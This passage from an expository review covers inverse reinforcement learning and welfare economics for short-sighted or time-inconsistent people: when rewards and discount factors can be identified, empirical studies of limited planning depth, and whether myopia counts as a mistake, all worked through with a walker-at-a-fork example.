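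A similar problem arises when the reward assumed to be known is wrong. The model still fits the observed choices perfectly, so researchers can't detect the error from the data, but Rawat and Rust warn that the model's predictions for new circumstances may be wrong.

### Exclusion restrictions

To learn the discount factor, economists look for two situations that offer a person the same immediate rewards but different prospects. The assumption that the immediate rewards are the same is called an exclusion restriction. If she chooses differently in the two situations, the different prospects must be the reason, and the size of the difference in her choices depends on how much weight she gives the future. In 2020 Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed that each restriction of this kind yields an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation has a finite number of solutions,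 but it may have more than one.

Moving F works on the same principle. Neither turn brings an immediate reward at either fork, and only the delay to F changes. Suppose the observer knows that N is worth 4, that β is 0.5 and that the walker discounts exponentially. She goes right on 47% of walks when F has a delay of 5, and on 68% when it has a delay of 3. Working back from these frequencies to the gaps in value gives

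Fγ⁵ − 4γ² = −0.28 and Fγ³ − 4γ² = 1.47.

Multiplying the second equation by γ² and subtracting the first removes F. With x = γ², what remains is

4x² − 2.53x + 0.28 = 0,

which has the solutions x = 0.49 and x = 0.14. So she may have γ = 0.7 and value F at 10, or have γ = 0.38 and value F at 38. Both explanations fit both forks exactly. A third fork settles the matter. With F at a delay of 2, she should go right on 81% of walks under the first explanation and 92% under the second.

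The same calculation can show that the walker doesn't discount exponentially. With a horizon of 3 and F worth 10, she goes right on 12% of walks at the original fork and 95% at the moved one. The equation becomes 4x² + 2x + 4 = 0, which has no real solution, so no discount factor explains her choices. An observer who assumed a value of γ and watched only one fork would not have discovered this.

Economists usually also assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match what tends to happen. Rawat and Rust state Abbring and Daljord's result under this assumption. A walker who hasn't heard that F has moved violates this assumption, and she looks less interested in F than she is.

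An observer who knows the rewards can infer beliefs instead of preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. With this assumption, they could estimate what servers believe about the effect of serving to one side or the other, and they traced poor choices to mistaken beliefs. Experimenters use the same approach when they set the rewards themselves to measure planning depth.

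### When the observer already knows the discount function

Skalse and Abate show that measuring people's discounting separately may not be enough for an observer to work out their rewards. They assume that the observer knows the person's discount function, her noise level, the environment and her exact choice probabilities in every state. The environment is finite and every walk ends within a fixed number of steps. The discount function can be any function that gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and later rewards weights between 0 and 1.

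Skalse and Abate first describe exactly which reward functions the observer can't tell apart when the person is naive or sophisticated. Two reward functions lead to the same noisy choices if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every available action by the same amount. They show that such changes always exist by working backwards from the end of the walk and adjusting only the immediate reward at each step. This also works for a fixed window, which gives rewards beyond it a weight of 0, because the immediate reward still has a weight of 1. They could not complete the description for resolute planners, because a resolute planner's values depend on how long ago she set out, and the reward function can't depend on that.

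Some of these changes are harmless, but others matter to anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Suppose a hyperbolic walker with k = 1 stands at the original fork, where N has a weight of 1/3 and F a weight of 1/6. If N is worth 4 and F is worth 7, the left path is ahead by 4/3 − 7/6 = 1/6. If N is worth 0.8 and F is worth 0.6, it is ahead by 0.8/3 − 0.6/6, which is also 1/6. Her choices at this fork are the same in both cases, however long the observer watches. Yet someone who wants to give her the larger reward should send her right in the first case and left in the second.

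Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any two discount functions that differ at some delay within the longest possible walk. If one of them is the person's, there is an environment in which, for every reward function, a second reward function produces the same behaviour under the person's discount function but different behaviour under the other. Unless the person discounts exponentially, the second reward function can even have a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. In their proof, the person can either stop or continue along a corridor. Skalse and Abate add x to the reward for stopping and x/d(t) to a reward t steps down the corridor, where d is the person's discount function. These additions cancel under d but not under the other discount function.

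This proof needs a small repair for a fixed window, because it divides by d(t), which is 0 beyond the horizon. A reward there has no weight, so it is enough to change that reward and leave the others as they are. For example, F could be worth anything to the walker with a horizon of 3 at the original fork.

Another theorem covers nearly every environment instead of a specially chosen one, requiring only that at least one action affects which state comes next, not counting the end of the walk. The same ambiguity then arises whenever the two discount functions differ in d(1)/d(0), the fraction of a reward's weight that remains after the first step of delay. The proof subtracts a reward from the step into some state and adds a larger one to the step out of it, so that the two changes cancel after discounting.

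For a hyperbolic walker with k = 2, this ratio is 1/3, so the theorem applies if the observer wants to know what would be best without discounting, where the ratio is 1. For a walker with a fixed window of at least one step, the ratio is also 1, so the theorem doesn't settle that question, though it does apply if the observer wants to plan for her with γ = 0.9. Whether the observer can work out what would be best for her without discounting then depends on the environment. At the original fork, the observer never learns what F is worth. On the straight road, where F lies three steps beyond N, a walker with a horizon of 3 can see F from N. The observer can infer the difference between the two rewards from how often she walks on, and that difference is enough to choose for her there.

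These results all concern a single environment, and observing a second can help. The two hyperbolic walkers who behave identically at the original fork behave differently once F moves to a delay of 3, where its weight is 1/4. The one who values F at 7 now compares 1.75 with 1.33 and tends to go right, while the other compares 0.15 with 0.27 and still tends to go left. Rawat and Rust cite a more general result by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing someone in two environments that work differently enough can determine her rewards up to a constant, though it assumes ordinary exponential discounting with a known discount factor. If the walker plans over a fixed window, the change has to bring the reward within that window. An observer learns nothing about a walker with a horizon of 3 when F moves from a delay of 5 to a delay of 4, because F is still beyond the horizon.

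### Several people who want the same things

If nobody can move F, the observer may still be able to watch other people. Suppose two walkers have the same tastes and make no mistakes, but at the original fork one always goes left and the other always goes right. Since the second walker waits longer for F, she must value it more than N. The first walker shares this preference, so her left turns must come from short-sightedness.

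Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study this situation in general. Each person discounts exponentially with her own unknown γ, and everyone has the same reward function, which depends on the state and not the action. One of their examples is taking patients off ventilators, where doctors may share a goal but differ in how much weight they give to quick improvements.

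The paper first considers people who choose with noise of a known strength. With |S| states, |A| actions and K people, the choices give K|S||A| equations. The unknowns are the |S| rewards and the value of each state to each person, or (K + 1)|S| in all. With ten states and two actions, two people give 40 equations in 30 unknowns, and three give 60 in 40. When there are more equations than unknowns, an observer who tries the wrong discount factors may find that no reward function fits. But the observer may also find one that fits and is wrong.

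Yao and colleagues tested this on three small artificial tasks, trying discount factors between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. With three people, a reward function that explained everyone's behaviour existed only at the true discount factors. When they tried two people in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that fitted perfectly, but about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks.

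Rawat and Rust summarise this work as showing that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. Yao and colleagues establish less than this. They prove results for a given set of discount factors, but the evidence that only the true set will fit comes from three small tasks in which the observer knew every expert's exact choice probabilities. They list the conditions for identifying the reward function as a question for future work.

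Observing a second person helps with the walker whose choices fit either γ = 0.7 and F worth 10, or γ = 0.38 and F worth 38. If the second person has γ = 0.9 and faces the same two forks, her choices fit only γ = 0.9 and F worth 10. If the two women have the same tastes, F is also worth 10 to the first, so her γ must be 0.7. This wouldn't work at a single fork, because each new person would add one frequency and one unknown discount factor, always leaving more unknowns than frequencies.

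In practice the observer sees limited data and needs an algorithm. Yao and colleagues found that extending a standard method in the obvious way could give several people the same discount factor even though their behaviour differed, so they developed two new methods. The first is for people who never make mistakes, and looks for rewards that make each person's choices clearly better than the alternatives wherever the data allow it. It put the discount factors in the right order in all three tasks, though its estimates in the simplest task, about 0, 0.35 and 1, were not the true values. The rewards it found also worked well in similar new tasks. The second method, for noisy choices, did about as well in two of the tasks, but in the simplest one it got one state's reward wrong and its average error on new tasks was 0.21, compared with 0.009 for the first method.

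This inference depends mostly on the assumption that the walkers share the same tastes, which behaviour alone can't confirm. If one walker goes left because she doesn't care for F, the observer will wrongly call her short-sighted. It may be safer to compare the same walker's choices when she is in a hurry and when she isn't, since people seem to plan less deeply when they have less time. Her tastes are more likely to stay the same than to match a stranger's, although being in a hurry may make her care more about getting something soon. Observing more people wouldn't help if they all had fixed planning windows too short to reach F, because none of their choices would show what F is worth to them.

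### Learning how a person plans from data

All these methods start from a family of planners, such as exponential discounters, and fit one or two parameters. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried to avoid choosing a family. They trained a neural network as the planner, turning a reward function into a policy, and used it to infer rewards from the behaviour of simulated people with various biases.

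A sufficiently flexible planner can explain any behaviour with any rewards, so inferring both also requires assumptions. Researchers have tried two versions. In the first, the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks, learns how she plans from those, and uses this to infer her rewards in other tasks. In the second, the observer doesn't know her rewards in any task and assumes that she is close to rational. The observer first trains a neural network to plan well, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit her behaviour. Both versions also assume that she plans in the same way in every task.

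Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated an exact planning algorithm, and the loss from using it was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and his colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases. Better networks could change this conclusion by reducing the loss, but they would not remove the need for assumptions.

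For the walker, assuming that some rewards are known would be much more useful than assuming that she is nearly rational. An observer could place rewards of known value at various distances and find that she ignores anything more than three steps away. The observer would then know that her left turns at the original fork are not evidence of what F is worth to her, and that to learn that, they should watch her where F is within three steps. Assuming that she is nearly rational could mislead the observer, because nothing she does at the original fork would give them a reason to reject that assumption.

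## What happens when these models are fitted to real people?

When fitted to people's behaviour, planning models with limited foresight usually predict it somewhat better than far-sighted ones do. There is much less evidence that they improve inferences about people's preferences, because researchers rarely know a person's true rewards outside laboratory tasks with set rewards.

### Crossing roads and overtaking cars

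Kim and colleagues inferred people's rewards while letting their planning depth vary between situations. In one computer game, 52 people guided a figure across a series of roads within 30 seconds. They scored points for moving the figure forward and finishing early, and lost points if a car hit it. In another game, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every other car before their fuel ran out. Driving faster earned more points, and 72% of the drives ended in a crash.

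For each participant, the researchers trained four policies that shared one reward function but had different planning depths. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the crossing game, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway. (They count the present step, so a depth of 5 is a horizon of 4 on the convention used here.) They adjusted the reward function to favour the participant's moves over the policies' moves, retrained the policies to earn more of that reward, and repeated the two steps many times. They then fitted a small neural network, the router, which gives each depth h a probability p(h | s) that depends on the state s. If πₕ is the policy with depth h, the predicted probability of an action is

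P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) · πₕ(a | s)

with the sum running over the four depths.

These planners can take rough account of rewards past their planning window because each policy has a critic, a network that learns from simulated play how much reward usually follows a given state. If the critics were perfect, all four policies would receive the same training signal on average, and depth would make no difference. In practice the critics make errors, and the policies behave differently. In one set of highway runs, the policies with a depth of 12 crashed on 87% of their drives, and those with a depth of 24 crashed on 78%.

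Kim and colleagues tested their models on road layouts and traffic kept out of the training data. The table shows how often participants took the action that each model predicted was most likely.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four depths, same mixture throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Four depths, mixture depends on the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
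| Plain imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

In the crossing game, a single limited planning depth accounts for more than half of the improvement over the standard method. On the highway, most of the improvement comes from mixing planning depths and letting the mixture depend on the state.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with foresight. In one highway run, giving the four policies equal weight everywhere matched 68.8% of moves, compared with 62.4% for the standard method and 72.0% with the router. Averaging several models often improves predictions even when they all have the same horizon, and none of the reward-learning methods in the comparison averaged several far-sighted policies. The router also learns directly from the participants' moves, unlike the standard method's policy.

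The imitation model, which learns which action a participant tends to take in each state, predicted moves best in both games. On the highway, participants left the controls alone on 79.4% of steps, so always predicting "no action" would have done as well as the imitation model and better than every model with a reward function. A more demanding test is to let the models play by themselves. On the highway, the model with the router overtook every car in a share of drives that differed from the participant's by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for the imitation model. This difference is small, and the main reason to accept less accurate predictions is that the imitation model does not estimate what the person wants.

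### Similar rewards from different horizons

The limited planners predicted people's moves better, but the inferred rewards changed little. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that their method and the standard one assigned to each action in the states a participant had visited. The average correlation was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. When they reran their own method on the same data, the two runs correlated at about 0.80 in the crossing game and 0.87 on the highway. Reruns of the standard method correlated at about 0.85 and 0.83.

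Changing the planner altered the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same method did. The choice of planner probably had some effect in the crossing game, since for 46 of the 52 participants the two methods agreed less with each other than repeated runs of the new method did.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement about what to do for someone. Suppose the walker passes five places whose true rewards are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 10, and an observer infers 0, 0, 0, 4 and 3.7. The correlation is 0.85. But someone who relied on the inferred rewards would take her to N, which is worth 4, instead of F, which is worth 10. (An estimate of 3.7 for F is what an observer gets by assuming no discounting when her discount factor is really 0.7.)

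The results also can't be checked against a true reward function. The games have a known score, but participants may care about other things, such as avoiding a crash for its own sake. Kim and colleagues treat the inferred rewards as a description of one person in one game. They don't claim to have found the person's true reward function, or one that would apply in a different environment.

The order of fitting also limited how much varying depth could affect the rewards. They first inferred the rewards, giving all four depths equal weight in every state, and then fitted the router with the rewards fixed. They did this because fitting everything together gave less accurate predictions. But the inferred rewards therefore depend on an equal weighting of depths that the finished model does not use.

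The fork shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the walker values N at 4 and F at 10, has a horizon of 5 on 40% of days and 3 on the rest, and chooses with noise (β = 0.5). She goes right on about 45% of days. An observer who starts by assuming that the two horizons are equally common will infer that she values F at 6.6. If the observer then keeps that value fixed and estimates how often she uses each horizon, the estimate will stay at 50%, because it already fits her choices at this fork exactly. The model underestimates both how much she values F and how often she is short-sighted.

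When training the policies, the researchers added their own reward to the inferred ones at the end of each simulated episode, including a penalty for collisions. The penalty discouraged collisions whatever the inferred rewards were, so the inferred rewards may not show how much a participant minded being hit. The researchers added the same reward when using the standard method, which may have made the two sets of rewards more alike.

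Even so, the inferred rewards reflected more than how often people chose each action. Kim and colleagues sorted moments in the crossing game into ten kinds, by whether the figure was on a road and how close the nearest car was. In six of them, participants waited more often than they moved forward, yet both methods gave moving forward the higher reward in all ten. This makes sense if people wanted to get across and waited only because stepping out would have been dangerous.

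### A ten-step horizon in Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used inverse reinforcement learning to work out which roads people prefer. They trained on about 110 million routes that drivers and riders of mopeds and scooters had taken. Their planner makes noisy choices for the first H steps and then follows the best route to the destination. It calculates the value of each place by starting with the value of the best route from there, V₀, and then repeating

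Vₙ(s) = log Σ exp( r(s, a) + Vₙ₋₁(s′) )

H times, where the sum runs over the possible turns a and s′ is the road that each turn leads to.

Suppose turning left leads to one route with a value of −10, while turning right leads, after another junction, to three routes with a value of −10.5 each. With a horizon of H = 1, the planner compares only the best route on each side and goes left with probability 0.62. With a longer horizon that includes the second junction, the three routes on the right have a combined value of −10.5 + log 3, or about −9.4, so the planner goes left with probability 0.35. An observer who saw someone turn left would therefore infer different preferences depending on H.

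This horizon limits how far ahead the planner considers alternative routes, but not how far ahead it counts rewards. A toll or a steep hill near the destination counts fully even when H is 1. At the fork, such a planner would always take F into account, so the study doesn't test whether people ignore distant rewards.

A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training took much less time than with an infinite horizon. The resulting method matched 50.3% of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.1% for the next-best method of inverse reinforcement learning. For mopeds and scooters, the figures were 55.6% and 55.5%. Barnes and colleagues call these differences statistically significant, but they used a lenient threshold of p < 0.122. The improvement over a hand-designed system was much larger, at 16% for driving and 24% for mopeds and scooters, but most of it came from learning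 rewards, which the other inverse reinforcement learning methods also do.

These results do show some effect on the inferred rewards. The researchers scored each method by searching for the best complete route under its rewards, whatever horizon they had used in training, so any difference in accuracy must come from the rewards. But the difference was small, and a better match with people's routes doesn't show which preferences the model had got wrong before.

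Barnes and colleagues suggest that a horizon of ten worked best because people consider all the routes within some distance and approximate beyond it. That may be true, but the data came from trips that used the app's navigation. Many people were presumably following its directions, so their routes may partly reflect how the app plans. The learned rewards can also include things that aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road, which corrected the map error and didn't reflect drivers' preferences.

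### Does the inferred depth describe the person?

If these models capture how a person plans, the planning depth inferred for that person should be related to other facts about them. The simplest approach gives each person a single depth. Kim and colleagues attribute it to Felso and Lieder's *Measuring individual differences in the depth of planning* (2022), which they also cite as evidence that people differ in how far ahead they plan. That paper is more relevant to differences in depth than to whether allowing for them improves the inferred rewards.

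Kim and colleagues used their own model to test whether anxiety was related to how much a participant's planning depth varied, and whether motor impulsivity (a tendency to act without thinking) was related to how that depth changed near a vehicle. They measured both traits with questionnaires. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Game | Depth measure and trait | Correlation | After allowing for game score |
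|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Variation in depth, anxiety | −0.295 (−0.53 to −0.02) | −0.225 (−0.48 to 0.05) |
| Crossing | Change near a vehicle, impulsivity | −0.175 (−0.39 to 0.06) | −0.245 (−0.46 to 0.01) |
| Highway | Change near a vehicle, impulsivity | 0.290 (p = 0.048) | 0.423 (p = 0.003) |

Only the anxiety result has an interval that excludes zero, and that interval includes zero after adjusting for the game score. When the researchers instead adjusted for how dangerous and difficult each participant's highway situations were, the correlation with impulsivity was 0.230, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.54.

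The correlations with impulsivity have opposite signs in the two games. Kim and colleagues point out that, near vehicles, the model shifted towards shallower planning in the crossing game and deeper planning on the highway. More impulsive people may shift further in whichever direction is usual for the game. This explanation would be more convincing if someone predicted the pattern in advance for a third game.

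The highway measure also changes a great deal when the researchers retrain the model on the same data, with a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.28 between training runs. If that correlation is about 0.2, an average over three runs has a reliability of roughly 0.43. The underlying correlation with impulsivity would then have to be about 0.65 to produce an observed correlation of 0.42, and higher still if the questionnaire is also imperfect. That would be surprisingly high for a game and a personality questionnaire, so the result may be partly due to chance.

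The anxiety result depends on how long Kim and colleagues fit the router. In one training run, the correlation was −0.30 after 10,000 fitting steps. It was −0.002 when they stopped fitting once predictions for withheld moves no longer improved. Their simulations also showed that the correlation could arise just because people differ in how often they use each depth, even if anxiety is unrelated to how they adjust depth to the situation. They suggest a better test, which would put the same person under time pressure and check whether her inferred depth falls.

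Chess provides clearer evidence of this kind. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, fitted a model in which players search through possible continuations until they use up a budget. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and in games that allowed more time, which agrees with the laboratory finding that practice and time increase planning depth. Budgets were also larger against stronger opponents, but this may be an effect of the players' own skill, since chess players usually face opponents of similar strength.

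The budgets improved predictions only slightly. A model that imitated players without any search predicted 42.1% of moves, a model with the same budget for everyone 43.6%, and a model with budgets fitted to players' ratings 44.2%. Jacob and colleagues didn't infer preferences, because they assumed that everyone wanted to win. They learned how to value chess positions before fitting the budgets.

In another test, a speaker saw three colours and described one of them so that a listener could pick it out. The budget here was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person would understand or choose the words, which is a limit on thinking but not a planning horizon. According to the fitted model, the least successful pairs used words literally, and more successful pairs sometimes thought about how a listener would take them. Allowing for this hardly helped to identify the colour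 the speaker meant. Accuracy was 83.3% for a purely literal model, 84.0% with budgets fitted to the players' skill, and 82.7% with budgets fitted to the difficulty of the round.

### Checking against known rewards and goals

To test whether modeling someone as a limited planner improves inferences about what they want, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Jacob and colleagues created such a case with simulated agents in a maze that had five exits with different rewards. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, then used a rule of thumb to judge how promising a place looked. The observer had to infer both the rewards and how far ahead the agents searched.

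The observer has to work out what an agent would do with every possible budget, but a single search can cover them all, because a search that goes one step deeper at a time produces all the shorter searches on the way. Similarly, running the Bellman update six times for the walker also gives her values for every horizon from 0 to 5. The observer can then weight the budgets by their probabilities, much as the router weights depths, except that the observer's weights depend on the agent and not on the state.

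The observer recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves. A noisy-rational model predicted 20%, and two models that assumed a fixed budget for everyone predicted 16% and 5%. The simulated agents chose partly at random, so even someone who knew the true rewards and budgets would have mispredicted some moves. The remaining errors therefore can't have come entirely from the inferred rewards, though Jacob and colleagues suggest they did. They compared the inferred budgets with the true ones but didn't do the same for the rewards, so it is hard to say how much the better model of planning helped with inferring preferences.

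Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, studied how to infer which of several goals someone is pursuing. In one of their puzzles, an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach a gem. The modelled agent searches until it has explored a randomly chosen number of states, carries out the most promising partial plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. An estimate of the remaining distance to the goal guides the search, so the agent can head in roughly the right direction from the start. A fixed-window planner would have no reason to prefer one move over another until the gem was within its window, because the only reward comes at the end.

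An agent that plans like this can fail in ways that reveal its goal. Suppose F lies behind two locked gates, the walker has one key, and another key hangs beside the fork. She leaves the second key behind, opens the first gate and gets stuck at the second. An observer who assumes perfect planning would conclude that she can't have wanted F, since otherwise she would have collected the second key first. Now suppose the observer thinks someone who wants F has a 40% chance of making this mistake, while someone who wants N has a 2% chance of opening the gate. If both goals seemed equally likely at first, the probability that she wants F rises to 95%.

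Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method tracks a set of possible goals and partial plans, and extends the plans only as the agent moves, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance. Across a range of puzzles, it did better than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, often with far less computation. Modelling limited planning therefore improved inferences about what an agent wanted in these puzzles, but choosing from a list of goals is easier than working out how much someone values each of several rewards. The two methods also differed in more than the planning horizon, because Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treated mistakes as noise in the agent's actions rather than as a result of limited search.

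Laboratory tasks could provide a similar check on the rewards inferred from real people's choices. In the six-box task, for example, the experimenters know how many points each move wins or loses. An observer could infer those points from people's choices twice, first assuming that people plan to the end and then allowing for limited depth and pruning, and see which estimates were closer to the true values. Wins would be easier to compare than losses, since people may dislike losing points more than they like winning them.

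## Is short-sightedness a mistake or part of what a person wants?

An observer who correctly infers that N is worth 4 to the walker and F is worth 10 may still not know how to help her. If she goes left at the fork because she didn't see F, she would thank someone for pointing it out. If she saw F but discounts it heavily, telling her about it wouldn't help, and she would object if someone closed the left-hand path for her own good.

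### Not foreseeing and not caring

A discount function can't distinguish short-sightedness that is a mistake from short-sightedness that is part of what a person wants. A weight of zero on everything more than three steps away fits both a walker who can't think that far ahead and one who can but doesn't care what happens then. Until someone tells them what lies ahead, the two make the same choices at every fork. If both see a sign that reads "10, five steps to the right", only the walker who hadn't thought as far as F changes her mind.

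While the observer is unsure whether the walker missed F or is impatient, a sign is better help than a barrier. It helps someone who missed F as much as a barrier would, and it leaves an impatient walker no worse off. With γ = 0.7, the impatient walker values the left path at 1.96 and the right path at 1.68, so a barrier would leave her 0.28 worse off by her own valuation at the fork. A walker may have missed F because thinking two more steps ahead didn't seem worth the effort, rather than through carelessness, and the sign saves her that effort.

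A hyperbolic discounter on the straight road, where reward F lies three steps beyond reward N, is a harder case. She knows about both rewards, but prefers F from a distance and N once she is close. She would learn nothing new from a sign, and the observer has to decide which of her two preferences to act on.

### The long-run view

One answer is to treat short-sightedness as a mistake and go by what a person prefers well before the time comes to act. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1997) study people who give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In their example, someone can do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people would put the work off, a choice their "long-run selves" would disapprove of.

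Economists turn this into a standard of welfare called the long-run criterion. They use the βδᵗ model of present bias but measure the person's welfare without β, the extra penalty on every delayed reward. Suppose the walker has β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. When she reaches N, she compares 4 for stopping there with 0.5 × 0.9³ × 10, or about 3.6, for going on to F, so she stops. Without β, F is worth about 7.3, so by the long-run criterion she should have walked on.

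The long-run criterion removes β but still discounts for delay. An exponential walker with γ = 0.7 has no β to remove, so the criterion endorses her choice of N. Someone who wants to send her to F has to argue that all discounting is an error, but her choices don't support that, since she prefers N at every distance.

The best argument for the long-run criterion is that the walker with β = 0.5 prefers F at every step except the one where she can take N. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, doubt that counting points of view can settle the matter. If the observer counts how often people face each kind of choice, immediate choices may outnumber distant ones. People may also judge their needs best when those needs are pressing. Asking the walker which of her opinions should prevail doesn't help either, because she would have to answer before she reached N, and her answer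 would be another opinion formed at a distance.

By the long-run criterion, even a slight bias toward the present can do serious harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that a small bias can severely harm only naive people, who don't foresee their own later choices, when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people, who do foresee them, when rewards are immediate.

Suppose β = 0.9 and δ = 1, and a chore that takes 10 units of effort today grows by 10% a day until a deadline in ten days. A naive person always prefers to do it tomorrow, because she weighs tomorrow's effort at only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times today's. She therefore does it on the last day, when it takes 25.9 units. A sophisticated person foresees that if she waited, she would do it in two days, when it takes 12.1. Since 0.9 × 12.1 = 10.9 is more than 10, she does it today. Now suppose that instead of a chore there is a reward that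 starts at 10, grows at the same rate and can be taken once. The naive person plans to wait until the last day but takes it one day early, when it is worth 23.6. The sophisticated person foresees that she would take it one day early, which makes her prefer to take it the day before that, and so on back to today, so she takes 10 now. Warning a naive person about her own weakness would therefore help with the chore but could make her lose more than half of the reward.

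### Respecting choices, except mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid deciding which opinion is the true one. In their approach, x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If she chooses x at one time and y at another, neither is better. They prove that this relation has no cycles, and that no other standard that is always consistent with her choices can rank more options.

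By this standard, N is better for the impatient walker at the fork, because she takes it with or without a sign. On the straight road, the walker with β = 0.5 makes different choices at different distances, so the observer has no grounds for judging either reward better for that walker.

The observer may be unable to rank two plans even when their rewards differ greatly. For people with this kind of bias who correctly foresee their own later choices, Bernheim and Rangel show that one plan counts as better than another only if it is worth more under a stricter discount. Its rewards are discounted by βδ for every step, as if the bias applied afresh each time, while the other plan keeps its ordinary value. One step before N, this makes F worth 0.41 and N worth 1.8. F's reward would have to be about 44 before the observer could call F better, or about 700 if the comparison started five steps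 before N.

They therefore let the observer discard some choices. A choice is suspect if the person misunderstood what she was choosing from, because she overlooked an option, forgot something relevant, forecast the consequences wrongly or was slow to learn from experience. A suspect choice is a mistake if it contradicts the choices she makes in situations that aren't suspect. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who steps in front of a car coming from the right because he looked left, not because he wanted to be hit.

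The walker who didn't see F fits this definition if she goes right once there is a sign. But Bernheim and Rangel define her options by the information available to her, so going left was a mistake if F was marked on a map in her pocket. If nothing could have told her about F, she understood her options as well as anyone could and was merely unlucky. She would welcome the sign in either case, so the observer can help her without calling her choice a mistake.

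Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices in which the person settles a whole plan at once. When she divides a budget over time, the best plan by this standard is the one she prefers at the start. If the first period is short, the standard comes close to the long-run criterion. This result holds only if she can shift the budget gradually between periods, so it doesn't determine which option is better on the straight road, where she gets all of N or all of F.

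### Doubts about an inner rational agent

Both approaches could be seen as attempts to recover what the walker would want if she reasoned properly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they criticise it for treating a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, so that removing the errors would uncover a consistent set of preferences. If there is no such agent, there may be no answer to which reward the hyperbolic walker really prefers. Thoma (2020) considers this a powerful critique of a common core in recent work on welfare.

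This objection has less force against Bernheim and Rangel's definition of a mistake, because they base welfare on choices and make no claim about underlying objectives. When the walker sees the sign and goes right, that choice is the evidence, so nobody has to imagine a better version of her. The objection is stronger against the long-run criterion, because removing β assumes that the remaining preferences are hers and that the bias isn't.

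*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, they don't require an inner agent who reasons them out. This seems right, but consistency alone doesn't favour F or N, because the hyperbolic walker's attitudes could fit together if she always preferred F or if she always preferred N.

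Sugden's alternative is to stop trying to satisfy reconstructed preferences. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that people could agree to. On the road, that would presumably mean leaving both rewards available and letting the walker stop where she likes. The observer then doesn't have to judge her true preferences, but a robot that has to fetch one of the two rewards for her still needs to know which one to fetch.

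### What evidence could bear on the question

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Suppose five walkers all stop at N on the straight road, for different reasons. An observer could tell them exactly what F is worth and how far away it is or, well before they reach N, offer them a way to commit to walking on.

| Why she stops at N | When told about F | When offered a binding commitment |
|---|---|---|
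| Horizon of 2, so F is out of view | walks on | sees no need for it |
| Patient, but forecasts F poorly | walks on | would rather keep her options open |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | still stops | refuses |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2, naive | still stops | sees no need for it |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2, sophisticated | still stops | pays for it |

Telling people about later consequences is the most useful of these tests because it separates poor foresight from impatience. The closest evidence is Enke and Graeber's result on expert advice to be more patient, which suggests that some impatience is a mistake. But people may also follow an expert out of deference, so simply stating the facts would be a cleaner test than giving advice.

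An observer can use demand for commitment to identify only the sophisticated hyperbolic walker, and that demand seems to be low. To tell the naive hyperbolic walker from the exponential one, the observer can ask each, five steps before N, which reward she would choose. The naive walker picks F and the exponential walker picks N.

Asking people afterwards whether they endorse their choice can mislead, because they may regret a choice they would make again. Suppose the exponential walker discounts the past as she discounts the future. She takes N at the fork. Three steps later, she values N at only 4 × 0.7³, or about 1.4, while F would be arriving now, worth 10. She wishes she had chosen F, yet she would choose N again tomorrow. Bernheim and Rangel note that choice experiments can't reveal how people weigh the past, because nobody can choose past consumption. Regret is better evidence of a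 mistake if the person also chooses differently next time.

### Systems that learn from short-sighted choices

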